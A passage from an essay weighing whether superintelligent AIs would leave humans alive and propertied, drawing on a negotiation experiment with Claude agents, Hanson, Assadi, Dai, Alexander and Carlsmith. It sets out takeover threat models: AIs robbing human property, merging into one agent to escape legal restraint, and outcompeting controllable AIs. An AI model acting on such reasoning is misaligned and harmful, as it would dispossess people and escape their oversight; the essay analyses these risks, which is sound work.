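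The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of humans. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging for as long as humans and AIs need each other, but people, unlike AIs, can't copy themselves to replace a trading partner.

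### Bargaining through a weaker agent

In the game, both sides gain equally from every exchange, but a better negotiator could take more. If the AIs got 5.5 from each exchange and humans got 0.5, the AIs would prefer peace to a successful attack after 910 exchanges, while humans would need more than 10,000.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how much a better negotiator can gain. Sixty-nine of its employees in San Francisco agreed to let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

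Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference until they had completed a survey. They exchanged goods based on the deals from one of the Opus-only markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

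People represented by Haiku did worse, making about two fewer deals on average than people represented by Opus. Comparing sales of the same items, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, $20.05. Some differences were much larger. For example, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

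Few people seem to have noticed the difference. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), giving Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what Opus had obtained for them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A modest preference could go undetected in such a small group, but the fairness ratings suggest that any sense of having lost out was weak.

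Telling an agent to haggle hard made no significant difference. Anthropic says this conflicts somewhat with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions and demographic characteristics did affect how their agents performed. It also says its results on the two models resemble those of a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues on how a model's size affects its skill at negotiating.

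*Project Deal* was a friendly market among colleagues. None of the agents could have taken the bicycle by force, so the stronger ones could gain only by getting better prices. The project is therefore good evidence about unequal bargaining under a law that both sides obey, but not about whether stronger agents would obey one. The gap between two models from the same company is also likely to be much smaller than the gap between a human and a superintelligence.

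One remedy would be for humans to have equally capable AIs negotiate for them. But they would have to trust those AIs to be loyal, and participants in *Project Deal* were poor judges of how well their agents had served them.

### Can humans retire on their property?

If human work loses all its value, people might still live on what they own. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, compares this to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly want neighbours who respect property and sell good things at low prices. Hanson thinks we should want the same from future robots, and should tolerate a wide range of values in them. If the robots kept the peace with us through the same law they used among themselves, our savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

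Several of Hanson's readers expected the robots to kill everyone instead. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he asked why people today don't kill the retired and divide up their property. One reason is that it would be hard to organise, since retired people have friends and relatives everywhere who would hear of the plan and resist it. Another is that everyone else would wonder which group would be next.

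Guive Assadi makes a similar argument for giving AIs property rights. His *The case for AI property rights* uses Alaska as an example. Excluding federal property, the state is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other forty-nine states could change the law and take it, but then no state's property would be safe. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that AIs would come to rely on the property system and would not want to undermine it by robbing humans.

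Suppose ten equally strong AIs own 10 units each and humans own 5. If the AIs robbed the humans and divided the proceeds equally, each would gain half a unit. If the robbery also raised an AI's chance of losing its own 10 units by 5 percentage points, its expected loss would equal its gain. A small fear of being robbed next could therefore protect humans, as long as they didn't own too much.

But the AIs might not have that fear. In the United States before the Civil War, the law protected white people's property while letting them own Black people as slaves. Few white people worried that they would be enslaved next, because the law drew the line by race. The line between humans and AIs would be at least as clear. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans did not respect the property of dodos, and that animals have only the legal protections that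 suit human values and tastes.

People also rob a minority even when doing so damages everyone's trade. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent and used the wealth it seized to find more victims. Foreign merchants could not recover loans from imprisoned debtors, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. This is the loss of confidence that Assadi predicts, but the prospect of it did not stop the Inquisition.

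Hanson would let artificial minds live and work among humans and share their banks and courts, so that any attack on humans would also affect others. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he also recommends strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which would let an older generation pay a younger one to preserve old loyalties. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that such protection lasts only while most of the powerful remain committed to the law. If people obey the law because of human traits such as empathy and conformity, robots without those traits may not.

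In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that can merge into one agent won't need law among themselves. The ten AIs in the example would become a single owner of 100 units, which could take the humans' 5 without anyone fearing they would be next. Dai concludes that preserving today's legal institutions to protect human retirement would probably be futile. He adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down could hardly merge with one that doesn't. AIs that humans could still control might then be left out of the merger and unable to compete with the merged agent.

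Dai is right about AIs that have already merged, but AIs may learn to merge only gradually. Until they have merged, Hanson's argument has some force, although each merger leaves fewer AIs that need to fear one another. Humans would do best to bargain while they still have something to offer. They might ask for a tiny share of the universe in return for their help, and insist that any successor the AIs build value giving them that share. This would be safer than a promise, because the successor would not be tempted to break the agreement. But humans would need a way to check the successor's design, and if they could do that, they might be able to build AIs that cared about them in the first place.

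The law could fail to protect retired humans even if every AI obeyed it. Suppose their savings double every ten years, while demand from AIs doubles the price of farmland every five years. After twenty years, their savings would buy a quarter as much land as before. People who already owned farms would be safe from rising prices, but clever AIs might persuade them to sell. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a lawful world in which all conscious beings eventually die, lose their property or fail to compete.

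### The strong might have been weak

So far, the strong have spared the weak because trading with them is useful or robbing them is risky. In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a reason that might apply to beings with no power at all. He published the post on 1 April, during Passover, and explained that Jewish tradition recommends Passover for speculating about God, and that an atheist who does so on April Fools' Day can always claim to be joking.

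Part of his argument relies on a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided it foresaw that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money. Paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a person who would pay could expect to gain $4,950 more than a person who would refuse.

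Alexander imagines superintelligences in different universes that work out what the others would agree to and join a pact to follow their average values. Stronger members could demand more weight for their values, but they might instead see their strength as luck and give weaker members extra weight, as they would have wanted if they had been weak. Alexander suggests that the pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is roughly what utilitarians believe morality requires.

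Whether this reasoning appeals to a superintelligence depends on its values. Suppose two AIs each had an even chance of controlling all of 100 units of matter. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could expect 50 units from the gamble and 50 from a pact to share equally, so it would have no reason to join the pact. If it instead valued matter at ten times the square root of the amount, the gamble would be worth 50 and the pact about 71. As in Tomasik's race for control, a guaranteed share appeals to the more cautious agent. The paperclip-maker would gain from a pact only if the weaker side could put some of the matter to better use.

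Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a commentary on the post, objects that it is unclear who counts. If every individual counts, the pact rewards whoever makes the most copies. With ten billion humans and a trillion copies of an AI, humans would have about 1 per cent of the weight, and the AI could reduce that share by copying itself again. If only one superintelligence from each universe counts, the pact no longer weighs everyone's interests equally, and humans get nothing unless their superintelligence cares about them.

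The thought experiment's starting point is also unclear. It is easy to imagine a superintelligence as the winner if it narrowly lost a race for power. But another might never have had a chance, for example because it valued leaving resources untouched, and Issawiki raises the question of whether such an AI should count equally with the others. The same question arises for humans beside a superintelligence, because the thought experiment doesn't settle whether the AI "might have been" a human or only another AI that lost. Writers who reason this way have also reached opposite conclusions about how much the distant future matters. Dai gives it less weight, while Holden Karnofsky gives more weight to moral views that focus on it.

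Some superintelligences might never join Alexander's pact. An agent that considers only the future effects of its actions refuses to pay after the coin lands tails, and Issawiki argues that such an agent would not rewrite itself to reason in Alexander's way. If most civilisations failed to give their machines the values they intended, the average of those machines' values could look quite alien to us. The pact may be consistent, but it gives humans little reason to expect protection.

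### Kindness without payment

The niceness that Carlsmith recommends doesn't depend on getting something in return, or on the thought that one might have been in the other's place. In an interview he discusses, Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. Fridman could escape and take over their world, but both men agree that he wouldn't slaughter the aliens on the way out. Carlsmith takes this as evidence that human values include more than a preference for some uses of matter over others. The aliens' wish not to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

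Even a little of this concern could protect humans, because we need so little. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI able to collect all of that light could leave us our share if it valued our survival even a millionth as much as everything else it could do with the Sun's energy. The danger is greatest before the AI leaves the Earth, when we are using much of what it could reach.

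Yudkowsky thinks that niceness of this kind is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't arise in AIs by default. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky may be right, but his essay is mainly about what niceness is and what it would require of us. He thinks we should try to be agents that aliens would not fear if they learned they were about to create us.

This applies to how humans treat AIs while humans are the stronger side. Yudkowsky once proposed that a sufficiently trustworthy AI should carry out what all of humanity would want on reflection, not only what its programmers want. Carlsmith argues that if we already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, they should plausibly have a say too. Excluding them merely for not being human would be prejudice, and if we excluded them for having different values, we would have reason to exclude many humans as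 well.

He also gives a practical reason. Humans and AIs with different values may for a time have comparable power, and AIs that could expect a fair place in the future would have more reason to help humans bring that future about. That reason weakens as AIs grow stronger. Humans would then depend on AIs to keep to the arrangement after they no longer needed to, as the Huguenots depended on the French crown.
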